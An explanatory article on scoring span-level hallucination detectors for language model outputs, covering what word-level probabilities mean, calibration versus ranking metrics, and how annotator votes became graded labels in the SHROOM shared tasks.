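# Span-level hallucination detection with probability scores: scoring, calibration, and graded versus binary labels

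## What a probability on a single word can mean

Span-level hallucination detection means finding the specific words in a machine-written text that are false or lack support. Language models write fluently even when their claims are false, so a wrong name or date in an otherwise sound paragraph is easy to miss. Some detectors give each word a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Much of the public evidence about these numbers comes from the SHROOM series of shared tasks, competitions in which organisers release texts and rank the teams' systems. The series began in 2024, moved to marked spans of text in 2025 under the name Mu-SHROOM, and turned to texts about images in 2026.

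The number looks like a probability, and most papers call it one. They agree less on what it is a probability of.

### One wrong date

Some months before the 2025 competition, the Mu-SHROOM organisers released generated answers with human labels so that teams could test their detectors. One answer came from Falcon-7B-instruct, a small open model, which was asked what year Chance the Rapper made his debut. It answered, "Chance the Rapper debuted in 2011." His first mixtape came out in April 2012.

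A detector that scores whole answers can only mark this one wrong. That is enough for a six-word answer but wasteful for a page of text because, as *MUCH* (2025) points out, a single score per answer can cause a long text to be rejected for one small error. A span-level detector marks only "2011". *FunghiFunghi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Ballout, Jansma and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the human labels, which are finer still, with 0.5455 on "2011" and 0.0909 on "debuted in". Those values match six of eleven annotators marking the first span and one of eleven marking the second. The table lists the labels beside the scores of a detector invented for the arithmetic below.

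| Words | Binary label | Graded label | Invented detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the Rapper | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| debuted in | 0 | 0.0909 | 0.4 |
| 2011 | 1 | 0.5455 | 0.7 |

A hallucination is content in generated text that is false, or that the given source, reference or image does not support. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) counts only lack of support. In one of its examples, a model summarises a passage about a man buying a Nubian goat and adds that the Nubian is a British breed. The addition is true, but it is a hallucination under this definition because the passage doesn't mention the breed's origin.

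A span is an unbroken stretch of text, identified by its start and end positions in characters. By convention, the end position is just past the last character, so "2011" occupies positions 29 to 33 of the answer. A token is the unit a language model reads and writes, either a word or part of a word. Human labels are given as character positions, but most detectors work in tokens, so researchers have to convert between the two. Ballout and colleagues did this by finding the tokens that contain the two ends of each marked span.

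A binary (or "hard") label is a yes-or-no mark on a character or token, and a graded (or "soft") label is a number from 0 to 1 in the same place. Graded labels usually come from the vote share, which is the fraction of annotators who marked the character. In Mu-SHROOM, according to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a span was included in the graded labels if at least one annotator marked it, and in the binary labels if more than half did. With six votes of eleven, "2011" is marked in the binary labels, while "debuted in", with one vote, is not. The labels are the target, and a score is the detector's own number for the same character or token. A cutoff is the value above which a score counts as a mark. With a cutoff of 0.5, the invented detector marks only "2011", and with 0.3 it marks "debuted in 2011".

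### Chance of error, vote share, order of suspicion

The natural reading of the 0.7 on "2011" is that the word's content has a 0.7 probability of being wrong. The SHROOM organisers describe the 2025 task similarly on the series' website, saying that teams had to predict where hallucinations occur and "how likely they are". Chen, Wang and Zhang (2025), who entered the competition, also read the score as the likelihood that each part of the output is hallucinatory.

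On the competition page *Welcome to SemEval-2025 Task-3*, the Mu-SHROOM organisers asked for a prediction, for every character, of "the probability that it is marked as a hallucination". On this reading, a score of 0.7 predicts that seven in ten annotators would mark the word, so it should be compared with the share of annotators who marked it.

On a third reading, the number only ranks words by how doubtful they are, so a word at 0.7 is more doubtful than a word at 0.4. Many scores support no stronger reading because of how they are calculated. *Hallucination Detectives at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir, 2025) splits an answer into phrases and gives each one a factuality score, which is a weighted average of the probability, from a separate model, that a reference text implies the phrase and the original model's confidence when it wrote the phrase. For a phrase placing a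 swimmer at the 2008 Olympics in Beijing, these two values were 0.011 and 0.111, and the weighted average was 0.051. Phrases below 0.5 counted as hallucinated. The 0.051 is a usable sign of trouble, but it isn't meant to be a fraction of any population of words or annotators. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2025) adds up two entropies (measures of how much repeated answers from a model vary) and a frequency, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 chosen by rule of thumb. An entropy can exceed 1, so the sum can fall outside the range of a probability.

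The score of 0.7 for the wrong date, "2011", is too low, too high or acceptable, depending on which of the three readings is used. As the probability that the word is wrong, 0.7 is too low, because the debut came in 2012 if a debut is a first release, and a detector with access to the discography should score "2011" near 1. As a forecast of the share of annotators who marked the word, it is too high, since only 0.5455 of them did. As a ranking, the scores are correct because they place "2011" above "debuted in" and "debuted in" above the name, as the human labels do. Scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would give the same ranking.

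Five of eleven people left a wrong date unmarked, and the label file does not record why. The musician did record his first mixtape in 2011, so an annotator who found this could reasonably let the answer pass. A vote share mixes this kind of doubt, about what the question means, with oversight and with disagreement over where an error begins and ends. The 0.0909 on "debuted in" probably reflects disagreement over boundaries. Changing the year to 2012 would correct the sentence, and so would keeping the year and changing the verb to "recorded his first mixtape in". The error is in the combination of verb and year, so marking only the year is a convention. CH-Wang and colleagues told their annotators to mark the smallest span that would need changing and gave them detailed guidelines, but still found sizable variation in the boundaries. A word can therefore have a low vote share even when the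 sentence around it is almost certainly false.

Vote shares are also coarse. With eleven annotators, a share can be 0.64 or 0.73 but not 0.7. *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026) reports that in the 2026 competition on image descriptions, a marked character has a value of 0.33, 0.67 or 1.00, depending on whether one, two or three annotators marked it.

### How to score marks, order and numbers

Intersection over union, or IoU, compares marks with marks. If $P$ is the set of characters that the detector marks and $G$ the set that the reference marks,

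$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}.$$

At a cutoff of 0.3, the hypothetical detector marks all 15 characters of "debuted in 2011", while the reference marks only the 4 in "2011", so IoU is 4/15 = 0.27. At a cutoff of 0.5, the detector marks only "2011" and IoU is 1. When neither the detector nor the reference marks anything, IoU is 0/0, and the organisers of a competition have to assign it a value.

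Token-level F1 does a similar job with tokens. Precision is the fraction of marked tokens that are hallucinated, recall is the fraction of hallucinated tokens that the detector marked, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

With whole words as tokens, the cutoff of 0.3 gives a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5. This count gives long spans more weight than short ones. To avoid this, CH-Wang and colleagues calculated the fraction of each predicted span covered by annotated spans, and of each annotated span covered by predicted spans, then averaged over spans.

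Both measures need a cutoff first. Rank correlation does not. Spearman's version replaces the scores and the graded labels by their ranks and asks how far the two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Without ties, with $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of item $i$ and $n$ the number of items,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If a detector swapped its scores for "Chance the Rapper" and "debuted in", $\rho$ would be 1 − 12/24 = 0.5, counting the three phrases as three items. Real texts have many tied characters, so $\rho$ is calculated as the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks, which is undefined if either list is constant.

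AUROC also measures order, but against yes-or-no outcomes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with a tie counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{hall}} > s_{\text{sound}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{hall}} = s_{\text{sound}}).$$

Suppose two hallucinated words have scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and two words that are not hallucinated have scores of 0.4 and 0.1. The hallucinated word has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings, so AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

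Calibration is about the numbers themselves. One word is either hallucinated or not, and its 0.7 can never be right or wrong alone. Over many words it can. Write $y$ for the outcome, 1 if hallucinated and 0 if not. A detector is calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it gives out,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid s = p) = p,$$

so that of ten words at 0.7, about seven turn out to be hallucinated. The expected calibration error, ECE, sums up the departures from this. It sorts the $N$ words into groups $b$ of similar score, with $n_b$ words in each, and averages the gap between the mean outcome $\bar y_b$ and the mean score $\bar s_b$:

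$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar s_b \rvert.$$

Suppose a detector assigns a probability of 0.7 to ten words, five of which are hallucinated, and 0.1 to thirty words, three of which are hallucinated. The assigned probability differs from the observed rate by 0.2 in the first group and 0 in the second. Weighting these differences by each group's share of the forty words gives an expected calibration error of 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.05.

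The Brier score skips the grouping and takes the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2.$$

The six words in the example have a score of (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.16 + 0.09)/6 = 0.073 against the binary labels. Lower scores are better.

These last measures force a choice between chance of error and vote share, because someone has to supply $y$. Suppose the outcome is the vote of one annotator drawn at random, and a fraction $q$ of annotators would mark the word. The expected squared error of a score $s$ is then

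$$(s - q)^2 + q(1 - q),$$

which is smallest at $s = q$. On "2011" the best possible score is therefore 0.5455, and even that one pays 0.248, a penalty for human disagreement that no detector can avoid. Let the outcome be the fact of the matter instead, and the best score is 1 and the penalty 0. A detector cannot be ideal on both counts.

### Halving every score

Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.8 to ten words, eight of which are hallucinated, and 0.2 to ten others, two of which are hallucinated. It is perfectly calibrated on these words. Halving every score would leave the ranking of the words unchanged, but the scores would then understate how often the words are hallucinated.

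| Measure | Original scores (0.8 and 0.2) | Halved scores (0.4 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the outcome | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.245 |
| IoU at a cutoff of 0.5, counted in words | 0.67 | 0 |

Halving every score leaves rank correlation and AUROC unchanged, because both depend only on which of two scores is larger. The same is true of squaring the scores, or of any other change that keeps their order and creates no ties. But halving ruins calibration, because words that scored 0.8 now score 0.4 and are still wrong eight times in ten. IoU also collapses because no score clears the old cutoff of 0.5, though lowering the cutoff to 0.25 would restore it in full.

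A detector can also have a low ECE without separating hallucinated words from sound ones. Half of these twenty words are hallucinated, so a detector that outputs 0.5 every time has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The risk is greater with ordinary text, where most words are sound. If one word in fifty is hallucinated, a detector that always outputs 0 has an ECE of only 0.02. A low ECE on single words therefore means little without a measure of ranking such as AUROC. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and poor ranking (the constant 0.5 scores 0.25), but it doesn't show which of the two is at fault.

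The literature on hallucinated spans often confuses calibration with ranking. Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, write that their rank correlation "rewards well-calibrated confidence profiles", but halving a detector's scores, as in the table, changes its calibration without changing its rank correlation. Ballout and colleagues obtained rank correlations between −0.21 and 0.01 in five languages, listed poor calibration among the possible causes, and called for better calibration. Many standard calibration methods preserve the order of the scores, so they would not have changed these correlations, which were low because the detector ranked the words in the wrong order.

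Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested six detection methods on whole answers rather than single words, and the method with the best AUROC did not have the best ECE. The 600 answers came from small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer gave the best AUROC, 0.688. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, gave the best ECE, 0.083. However, semantic entropy was one of three methods that gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to incorrect ones on these models, so Cherif had to correct the direction of its scores before measuring the ECE. Larger models may well behave differently.

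### What people want the number for

The oldest use of these probabilities is to highlight uncertain text for the reader. The pipeline in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) splits a text into single claims, pools the uncertainty of the tokens in each, and highlights a claim if the result passes a cutoff chosen on separate data. Programmers who tried word-level highlighting of machine-written code for *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) said that the cutoff matters a lot, and one of them did not want "a sea of color" on the screen. People interviewed for *U-Lens* (2026) doubted full sentences and longer passages as well as single words, and had trouble deciding what should count as uncertain.

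It is unclear whether highlighting uncertain words helps readers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions each, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group of 48 saw each word shaded by its uncertainty, could point at a word to read the exact value, and could move the cutoff. They agreed with the AI more often than a group without shading (0.730 against 0.674) but were no more accurate (0.648 against 0.657, a difference well within chance). Some called the shading an "attention guide" and others "visual noise". The shading showed one minus the probability that the model gave the word while writing, with no calibration. That value can be as high for a rare but correct drug name as for an error. The experiment is therefore evidence against showing readers raw word probabilities, but it did not test a calibrated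 chance of error, as Villavicencio and colleagues acknowledge.

Choosing what to check requires only that the scores be in the right order. An editor with time to look up twenty facts would check the twenty with the highest scores, and halving every score would not change which twenty those are. Calibration matters when the editor wants to know how many errors the text contains, or whether twenty checks are enough. If each score is a calibrated probability that a word is wrong, the sum of the scores is the expected number of wrong words, and halving the scores would halve that estimate.

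The number can also set off a correction without any human in between. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that a model could back up and rewrite as soon as a detector flags a word, or that a training procedure could subtract a reward at the very token where the trouble starts. Here somebody has to decide how much suspicion justifies acting. Let a needless rewrite cost $c$ and a missed error cost $m$. At a chance of error $p$, rewriting costs $(1-p)c$ on average and leaving the word alone costs $pm$, so rewriting pays when

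$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}.$$

If a missed error is four times as bad as a needless rewrite, the cutoff is 0.2. A word with a 0.3 chance of being wrong should then be rewritten, but a detector that halves its scores would give it 0.15, and the word would stay. The rule also fails when the score is a perfectly accurate share of annotators' votes. The wrong debut year, at 0.5455, would exceed the cutoff, but an error that only one annotator in eleven had the knowledge or patience to catch would score 0.09 and stay in the text.

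## How annotators' votes became graded labels

The SHROOM series introduced graded labels a year before it introduced marked spans. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition, for which five people judged each of 4,000 machine-written English texts as a whole. The texts were translations, paraphrases and dictionary definitions, each paired with a reference text. Annotators answered yes or no to whether the output contained only information that the reference supported. The majority answer became the binary label, and the fraction of the five who found unsupported content became the graded one.

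The organisers wanted to know whether hallucination is binary or a matter of degree. If it were binary, all five annotators should have agreed on most items. But they split three to two on 29 to 32% of the items, depending on the part of the dataset. One of these items involved the word "cigarette", and fact-checking cannot settle whether the word covers anything rolled up and smoked, as some speakers use it, or only tobacco, as others do.

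Mickus and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a "gradient phenomenon". The votes alone don't establish that, and they concede that a larger pool of annotators might have produced clearer majorities. If every item had a clear answer and each annotator independently got it wrong 22% of the time, three-to-two splits would occur on 29% of items, about as often as they did. An error rate of 22% is high, but the annotators were paid online workers, screened only for fluent English and for not having taken part in the pilot. The organisers also reread 200 judgments by ten annotators, including the five fastest, and could reconstruct a reason for every one. This makes carelessness less likely, though a judgment made for a reason can still be wrong.

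The split items also limited how accurate detectors could be. The best systems misclassified 15 to 19% of the test items. A detector that judged every clear item correctly and guessed at random on the split ones would misclassify about 15%, so the top scores are consistent with guessing wherever the annotators disagreed.

### Fourteen languages and 38 models

In 2025 the organisers asked annotators to mark the hallucinated words in the Mu-SHROOM data (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 3*). For each of 14 languages, an organiser who knew the language read 200 Wikipedia pages (100 for Catalan, Czech, Basque and Farsi) and wrote one question per page. The questions had to be factual and have a closed set of answers, such as names, places or numbers. Open-weight language models (38 in total) then produced several answers to each question under different sampling settings.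 The organiser kept one answer that was fluent and relevant, and that appeared to contain a hallucination or was otherwise worth annotating.

The organisers chose answers that seemed to contain errors, which matters if the labels are read as probabilities. Hallucinated words are probably more common in the dataset than in the models' ordinary output, so a detector calibrated on the dataset would probably give scores that are too high on ordinary output. The size of the effect is hard to guess because the models often made mistakes anyway. In separate random samples of 100 outputs in each of nine languages, the organisers counted between 46 factual mistakes (in Basque) and 97 (in Arabic). The mix of models is also uneven. One model, Project Indus, wrote more than 85% of the Hindi test answers, so the Hindi results mostly reflect that model.

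Annotators saw the question, the answer and the Wikipedia page, and highlighted whatever the page did not support. They were to mark the fewest characters they would have to edit or delete to make the answer correct, to be conservative, and to prefer content words to function words such as "the" or "in". They could consult other Wikipedia articles but no other sources.

Annotators can follow these instructions carefully and still disagree. The guidelines define a hallucination as content that the reference does not support, but the editing rule is about what would make the answer correct. An annotator who follows the definition will mark a true detail that is missing from Wikipedia, while one who follows the editing rule may leave it unmarked. Annotators also cannot apply the rule about fewest characters literally. Changing "2011" to "2012" means editing one digit, but the label on the Chance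 the Rapper answer covers all four.

Annotators either highlighted a character or left it unmarked, so their marks could not show partial doubt. As a last resort, someone unsure about an item could write "UNSURE" in a comment box. But a person who was 60% sure that a date was wrong cast the same vote as a person who was certain, so the gradation in a graded label comes entirely from how many annotators highlighted each character.

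### From votes to a number

Let $n$ people annotate an answer, and let $C_j$ be the set of characters that person $j$ highlights. The graded label of character $c$ is its vote share,

$$v_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{c \in C_j\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

The number of annotators varied by language. In most languages, the same three people annotated everything. Six people annotated the Spanish test set. For English and Chinese, the organisers used large pools in which each person annotated about 20 answers, so some English answers had as many as 12 annotators and some Chinese answers had six.

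A vote share from three people is only a rough estimate of the share in a larger group. If half of all competent annotators would mark a word, the share among three of them has a standard error of 0.29, compared with 0.14 among twelve. A word labeled 0.33 in the Finnish data may therefore be one that most annotators would mark or one that almost none would.

The number of annotators also affects the binary labels. A positive label requires more than half the votes, so a tie among an even number of annotators leaves the word unmarked. If half of all annotators would mark a word, it has a one-in-two chance of a positive label from three people. With six people, at least four must mark it, and the chance drops to 22/64, or about one in three. So the same opinions would produce fewer positive labels in Spanish than in French.

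### Agreement and the number of annotators

To measure agreement, Vázquez and colleagues extended intersection over union to more than two people. With $C_{\text{all}}$ as the set of characters that at least one annotator marked,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n\,|C_{\text{all}}|}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{all}}} \mathbf{1}\{c \in C_j\}.$$

Swapping the two sums shows that agreement on an answer is the average of $v_c$ over $C_{\text{all}}$, which is the mean of its nonzero graded labels. For the Chance the Rapper answer, averaging the labels that Ballout and colleagues reproduce for the 15 characters of "debuted in 2011" gives an agreement of 0.21.

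| Language (test set) | Annotators per answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | usually 3 | 0.87 |
| French | usually 3 | 0.81 |
| Catalan, Hindi | usually 3 | 0.80 |
| Finnish | usually 3 | 0.79 |
| Swedish | usually 3 | 0.78 |
| Arabic | usually 3 | 0.76 |
| Farsi | usually 3 | 0.75 |
| Basque | usually 3 | 0.74 |
| German | usually 3 | 0.72 |
| Czech | usually 3 | 0.71 |
| Chinese | up to 6 | 0.58 |
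| Spanish | 6 | 0.51 |
| English | up to 12 | 0.49 |

The three languages with the most annotators have the lowest agreement, partly because of how agreement is calculated. Every character in $C_{\text{all}}$ has at least one vote, so agreement can never fall below $1/n$. A character that only one person marked counts as 0.33 with three annotators and 0.08 with twelve. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who marks a character that nobody else does.

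The effect can be large even when nobody's opinion changes. If each annotator independently has a chance $q$ of marking a character, its expected vote share, given that at least one person marked it, is

$$\frac{q}{1-(1-q)^n}.$$

For a character that one person in ten would mark, this is 0.37 with three annotators and 0.14 with twelve.

The organisers drew random subsets of two to six annotations per answer from their own English, Spanish and Chinese data, repeated the draw 100 times, and recalculated agreement. Agreement fell as the subsets grew. They add that the number of annotators does not explain all of the disagreement. They suggest that differences in working conditions between languages may also have contributed, or that hallucinations may be different in kind in languages for which models have more training data.

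Neither suggestion fits all the figures. The organisers briefed annotators in every language except English and Chinese, which might explain the low agreement in those two, but the Spanish annotators were briefed and still agreed less than the Chinese ones. French and German also have plenty of training data, and their agreement was 0.81 and 0.72. The gap between Italian and English is therefore poor evidence that Italian hallucinations are easier to identify. A fair comparison would need the same number of annotators working under the same conditions in both languages.

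### Whether and where

Vázquez and colleagues report "genuine disagreement" among their annotators over where a hallucination begins and ends. A vote share combines both this disagreement and any disagreement over whether the statement is false.

Take "Chance the Rapper debuted in 2011" again, this time with six invented annotators, who may blame either the year or the verb.

| What the six annotators do | Share who see an error | Label on "debuted in" | Label on "2011" | Binary label |
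|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three mark "2011", three mark nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing marked |
| Three mark "2011", the other three mark "debuted in" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | nothing marked |
| All mark "2011", and three of them also mark "debuted in" | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | "2011" |

The annotators are evenly divided over whether the sentence is wrong in the first row, and they all think it is wrong in the second. Yet the label for "2011" and the agreement measure are both 0.5 in each row. The binary label does even worse in the second row. All six annotators found an error, but no word got more than half the votes, so the answer is recorded in the dataset as having no hallucination.

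For a sentence with a single claim, the two kinds of disagreement can be separated. Let $d$ be the share of annotators who marked anything in the sentence, and let $b_c$ be the share of those people whose marks include character $c$. Then

$$v_c = d \cdot b_c.$$

The label on "2011" is 0.5 × 1 in the first row and 1 × 0.5 in the second. An editor needs $d$ to decide which sentences to check, whereas $b_c$ matters only for deciding how far the highlighting should extend. A detector that learns only from $v_c$ cannot distinguish a doubtful error from a certain error with unclear boundaries. The Mu-SHROOM organisers published the raw annotations alongside the labels, so someone could estimate both factors for that data after dividing the answers into claims.

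Disagreement about span boundaries also complicates the comparison with 2024. Annotators in the first competition judged whole outputs, so a label of 0.4 means that two in five found unsupported content. In the 2025 data, a word can have a label of 0.4 even if every annotator found the error, because some may have left that word out of the span they marked.

### Rewriting instead of marking

One remedy for disagreement about where to mark hallucinations is to have people correct the text instead. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, asked 40 new participants to do this for the 150 answers of the Chinese test set. Each participant rewrote 15 answers in a word processor that recorded every deletion and insertion. Half checked facts with Google and half with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could search for sources. Each answer was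 rewritten by two people from each group, giving 600 rewrites. Any text that a participant deleted counted as a hallucination.

Liu and colleagues measured agreement as the share of pairs of annotators who treated a token the same way. If $k$ of $n$ people deleted or marked token $i$,

$$a_i = 1 - \frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)/2},$$

and the agreement on an answer is the average over its tokens. Unlike the Mu-SHROOM measure, this one gives credit when people agree to leave a token alone. The average was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for the original span marking.

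The average of 0.462 is strangely low. With six annotators, $a_i$ is lowest at 0.4, when they split three to three, and tokens that nobody marked score 1. An average of 0.462 over whole answers would mean that almost every token was close to an even split. The calculation may have covered only the spans listed in the Mu-SHROOM label files, which omit text that nobody marked. If so, the true gap between the two methods is smaller than the difference between 0.756 and 0.462.

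The rewriters also removed more text than the original annotators had marked. The table shows the average number of tokens per answer that counted as hallucinated, by how many annotators had to agree.

| Agreement required | Span marking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195.10 | 269.18 |
| 75% | 87.25 | 225.66 |
| 100% | 30.20 | 156.75 |

Requiring everyone to agree cuts the span-marked text by about 85% and the rewritten text by about 42%. Some of that difference comes from group size, since four people agree unanimously more often than six. If each person had an 80% chance of catching a given token, all four would catch it 41% of the time and all six 26% of the time. That is a ratio of about 1.6, much less than the fivefold difference in the bottom row.

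It is harder to say how much of the rest is due to rewriting, because the new participants had Google or GPT-4o, the original annotators had only Wikipedia, and no group marked spans with the better tools. Liu and colleagues take the larger counts to mean that participants found more hallucinations, but they counted tokens, and a longer deletion isn't necessarily another error. For example, one answer said that David Sandberg's first film as a director was *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* and that it won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. A participant replaced the title with *Lights Out*, corrected the year, and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, but the sentence made no sense after the correction. An annotator trying to mark as few characters as possible might well have left it alone.

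When rewriting, participants from outside computer science deleted about 25% more tokens than those with a computing background (4,068 against 3,246 over 15 answers). Liu and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that many of the participants from outside computer science had studied the humanities and knew more about the history and art in the questions. If so, a vote share depends partly on what the annotators studied. The choice between Google and GPT-4o made no significant difference.

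One answer that Liu and colleagues examine closely suggests that rewriting reduces disagreement about where an error starts and stops more than disagreement about whether something is an error. The answer lists films by the director Andrei Konchalovsky and then breaks down into nonsense about "18% white people". The original annotations covered only some of the nonsense and treated percent signs and brackets inconsistently. The majority label also covered the first two characters of the three-character Chinese word for "producer", although Konchalovsky is a producer. All four rewriters deleted the nonsense, and hardly any disagreement about boundaries remained. They still disagreed about whether the spelling of the director's name was an error, and one of them missed a film that was not his. Liu and colleagues did not sort the disagreements in the other 149 answers this way. If the others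 are similar, many of the low vote shares in the Chinese data reflect the difficulty of choosing where to start and stop a highlight, and are weak evidence of how likely the text is to be false.

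## How Mu-SHROOM scored detectors, and what the scores showed

A Mu-SHROOM entry could contain two lists for each answer: the spans the detector marked, and spans that each had a number from 0 to 1. The organisers compared the marked spans with the binary labels by IoU, and the numbers with the vote shares by rank correlation. A team could produce the two lists by different methods, so an entry's two scores may in effect be for two different detectors.

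### The scoring rules

For IoU, the reference is the set of characters that more than half of the annotators marked. The correlation is Spearman's $\rho(s, v)$ over all the answer's characters, where $s_c$ is the detector's number for character $c$ and $v_c$ is that character's vote share. The score for a language is the mean over its answers.

Clean texts, in which the annotators marked no hallucination, need special rules. The organisers award an IoU of 1 if the detector also marks nothing and 0 if it marks even one character. For the correlation, they award 1 if the annotators' and the detector's probabilities are both constant across the text, and 0 if only one of them is. A detector whose scores on a clean text vary between 0.01 and 0.02 marks nothing at any sensible cutoff, but it still gets a correlation of 0.

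A text can also count as hallucination-free for one metric but not for the other. If only one annotator in three marks a word, no character has a majority of votes, but the vote shares still vary from character to character. A detector that returns two empty lists then gets an IoU of 1 and a correlation of 0 on that text.

Some teams submitted only probabilities or only binary labels, and the organisers' scoring program derived the missing set. It labelled every character with a probability above 0.5 as hallucinated, and it converted binary labels to probabilities of 1 for hallucinated characters and 0 for the rest.

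The organisers ranked teams separately in each language by IoU and used the correlation only to break ties. Ties are rare when scores are reported to four decimal places, so a team that wanted a high rank had little reason to improve its graded scores.

### Ten words, two detectors

Suppose three annotators read a ten-word answer. All three mark words five and six as hallucinated, two mark word seven, and one marks word four. Detector A gives cautious probabilities, and detector B gives a yes or no. For simplicity, each word counts as one unit.

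| Words | Vote share | Binary label | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 7 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 8–10 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

Detector A ranks the words in the same order as the annotators, so its correlation is 1. None of its scores reaches 0.5, so the conversion rule marks no words and its IoU is 0.

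Detector B matches the binary labels and has an IoU of 1. Its correlation takes a little more work because of the ties. Among the vote shares, the six zeros share rank 3.5, word four has rank 7, word seven has rank 8, and words five and six share rank 9.5. In detector B's list, the seven unmarked words share rank 4 and the three marked words share rank 9. The Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks is

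$$\rho = \frac{52.5}{\sqrt{64.5 \times 52.5}} \approx 0.90.$$

The Brier score against the vote shares (the mean of $(s_i - v_i)^2$) depends on the actual values of the scores. The last column of the next table shows the effect of multiplying all of detector A's scores by 2.5.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B | Detector A × 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| IoU at a cutoff of 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
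| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.091 | 0.022 | 0.003 |

Detector A's only fault is the scale of its scores, but its IoU is the same as if it had found nothing. The distance between scores and vote shares is about a quarter as large for the yes-or-no detector as for detector A in its original form.

A detector that gives only yes-or-no answers can still have a high rank correlation. One that flagged only words four to seven, the words with at least one vote, would have a correlation of 0.96. That is higher than detector B's correlation, even though detector B has a higher IoU (against 0.75) and a better Brier score (against 0.056). Most of the correlation comes from separating words that somebody marked from words that nobody did, and the order among the marked words adds little.

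It is much less generous to small differences among sound words. Suppose detector A gave the six unmarked words scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.06, instead of 0.02 each. For any practical purpose these are the same scores, but the vote shares are tied on those words and the scores no longer are. The correlation falls from 1 to 0.89, just below detector B's. In a long text where a fraction $p$ of the characters has any votes, a detector that gives every character a different score can reach at most about

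$$\sqrt{1-(1-p)^3},$$

even if it never puts a sound character above a marked one. That ceiling is 0.85 for $p = 0.35$ and 0.52 for $p = 0.1$. A classifier that outputs some small positive number for every token pays this penalty, and a prompted model that returns a few spans avoids it.

### What the entries scored

The competition drew 43 teams and 2,618 submissions across the 14 languages. The winning IoU was 0.55 in Chinese and 0.53 in Spanish, but 0.57 earned only third place in English and 0.58 only fifth in German. IoU scores are therefore hard to compare across languages.

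One reason is the amount of text that annotators marked. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *YNU-HPCC at SemEval-2025 Task3*, list the scores of a baseline that marks every character of every answer as hallucinated. Its IoU was 0.48 in Chinese and 0.35 in English. This baseline's IoU on an answer equals the fraction of the answer that a majority of annotators marked, so about half of an average Chinese answer and a third of an average English one counted as hallucinated. The winning Chinese system beat the baseline by less than 0.08. Chen and colleagues' own system, which prompted Anthropic's Claude 3.5, came fifth in Chinese with an IoU of 0.4769, just below the baseline's 0.4772.

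The organisers also analysed teams' descriptions of their systems and found that systems that retrieved reference texts did better than those that relied on what a model had learned in training. Comparisons between teams can't show that retrieval was the cause, since a team that builds a search system may also take more care elsewhere. But *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues, 2025) compared two detectors with and without retrieval from 21 million passages of the English Wikipedia. One detector was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with a prompt and two examples, and the other was XLM-RoBERTa, a much smaller model that they trained to classify tokens.

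| IoU on the test set | English | German | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no retrieval | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with retrieval | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Token classifier, no retrieval | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Token classifier, with retrieval | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Retrieval raised both detectors' scores in all four languages, by 0.05 to 0.19. Part of the gain may be specific to this competition, because the annotators judged answers against Wikipedia and a detector that searches Wikipedia has access to the same source. But the retrieved passages are not enough by themselves. A simple rule that marked every token missing from them had an IoU of 0.36 in English, about the same as marking every token.

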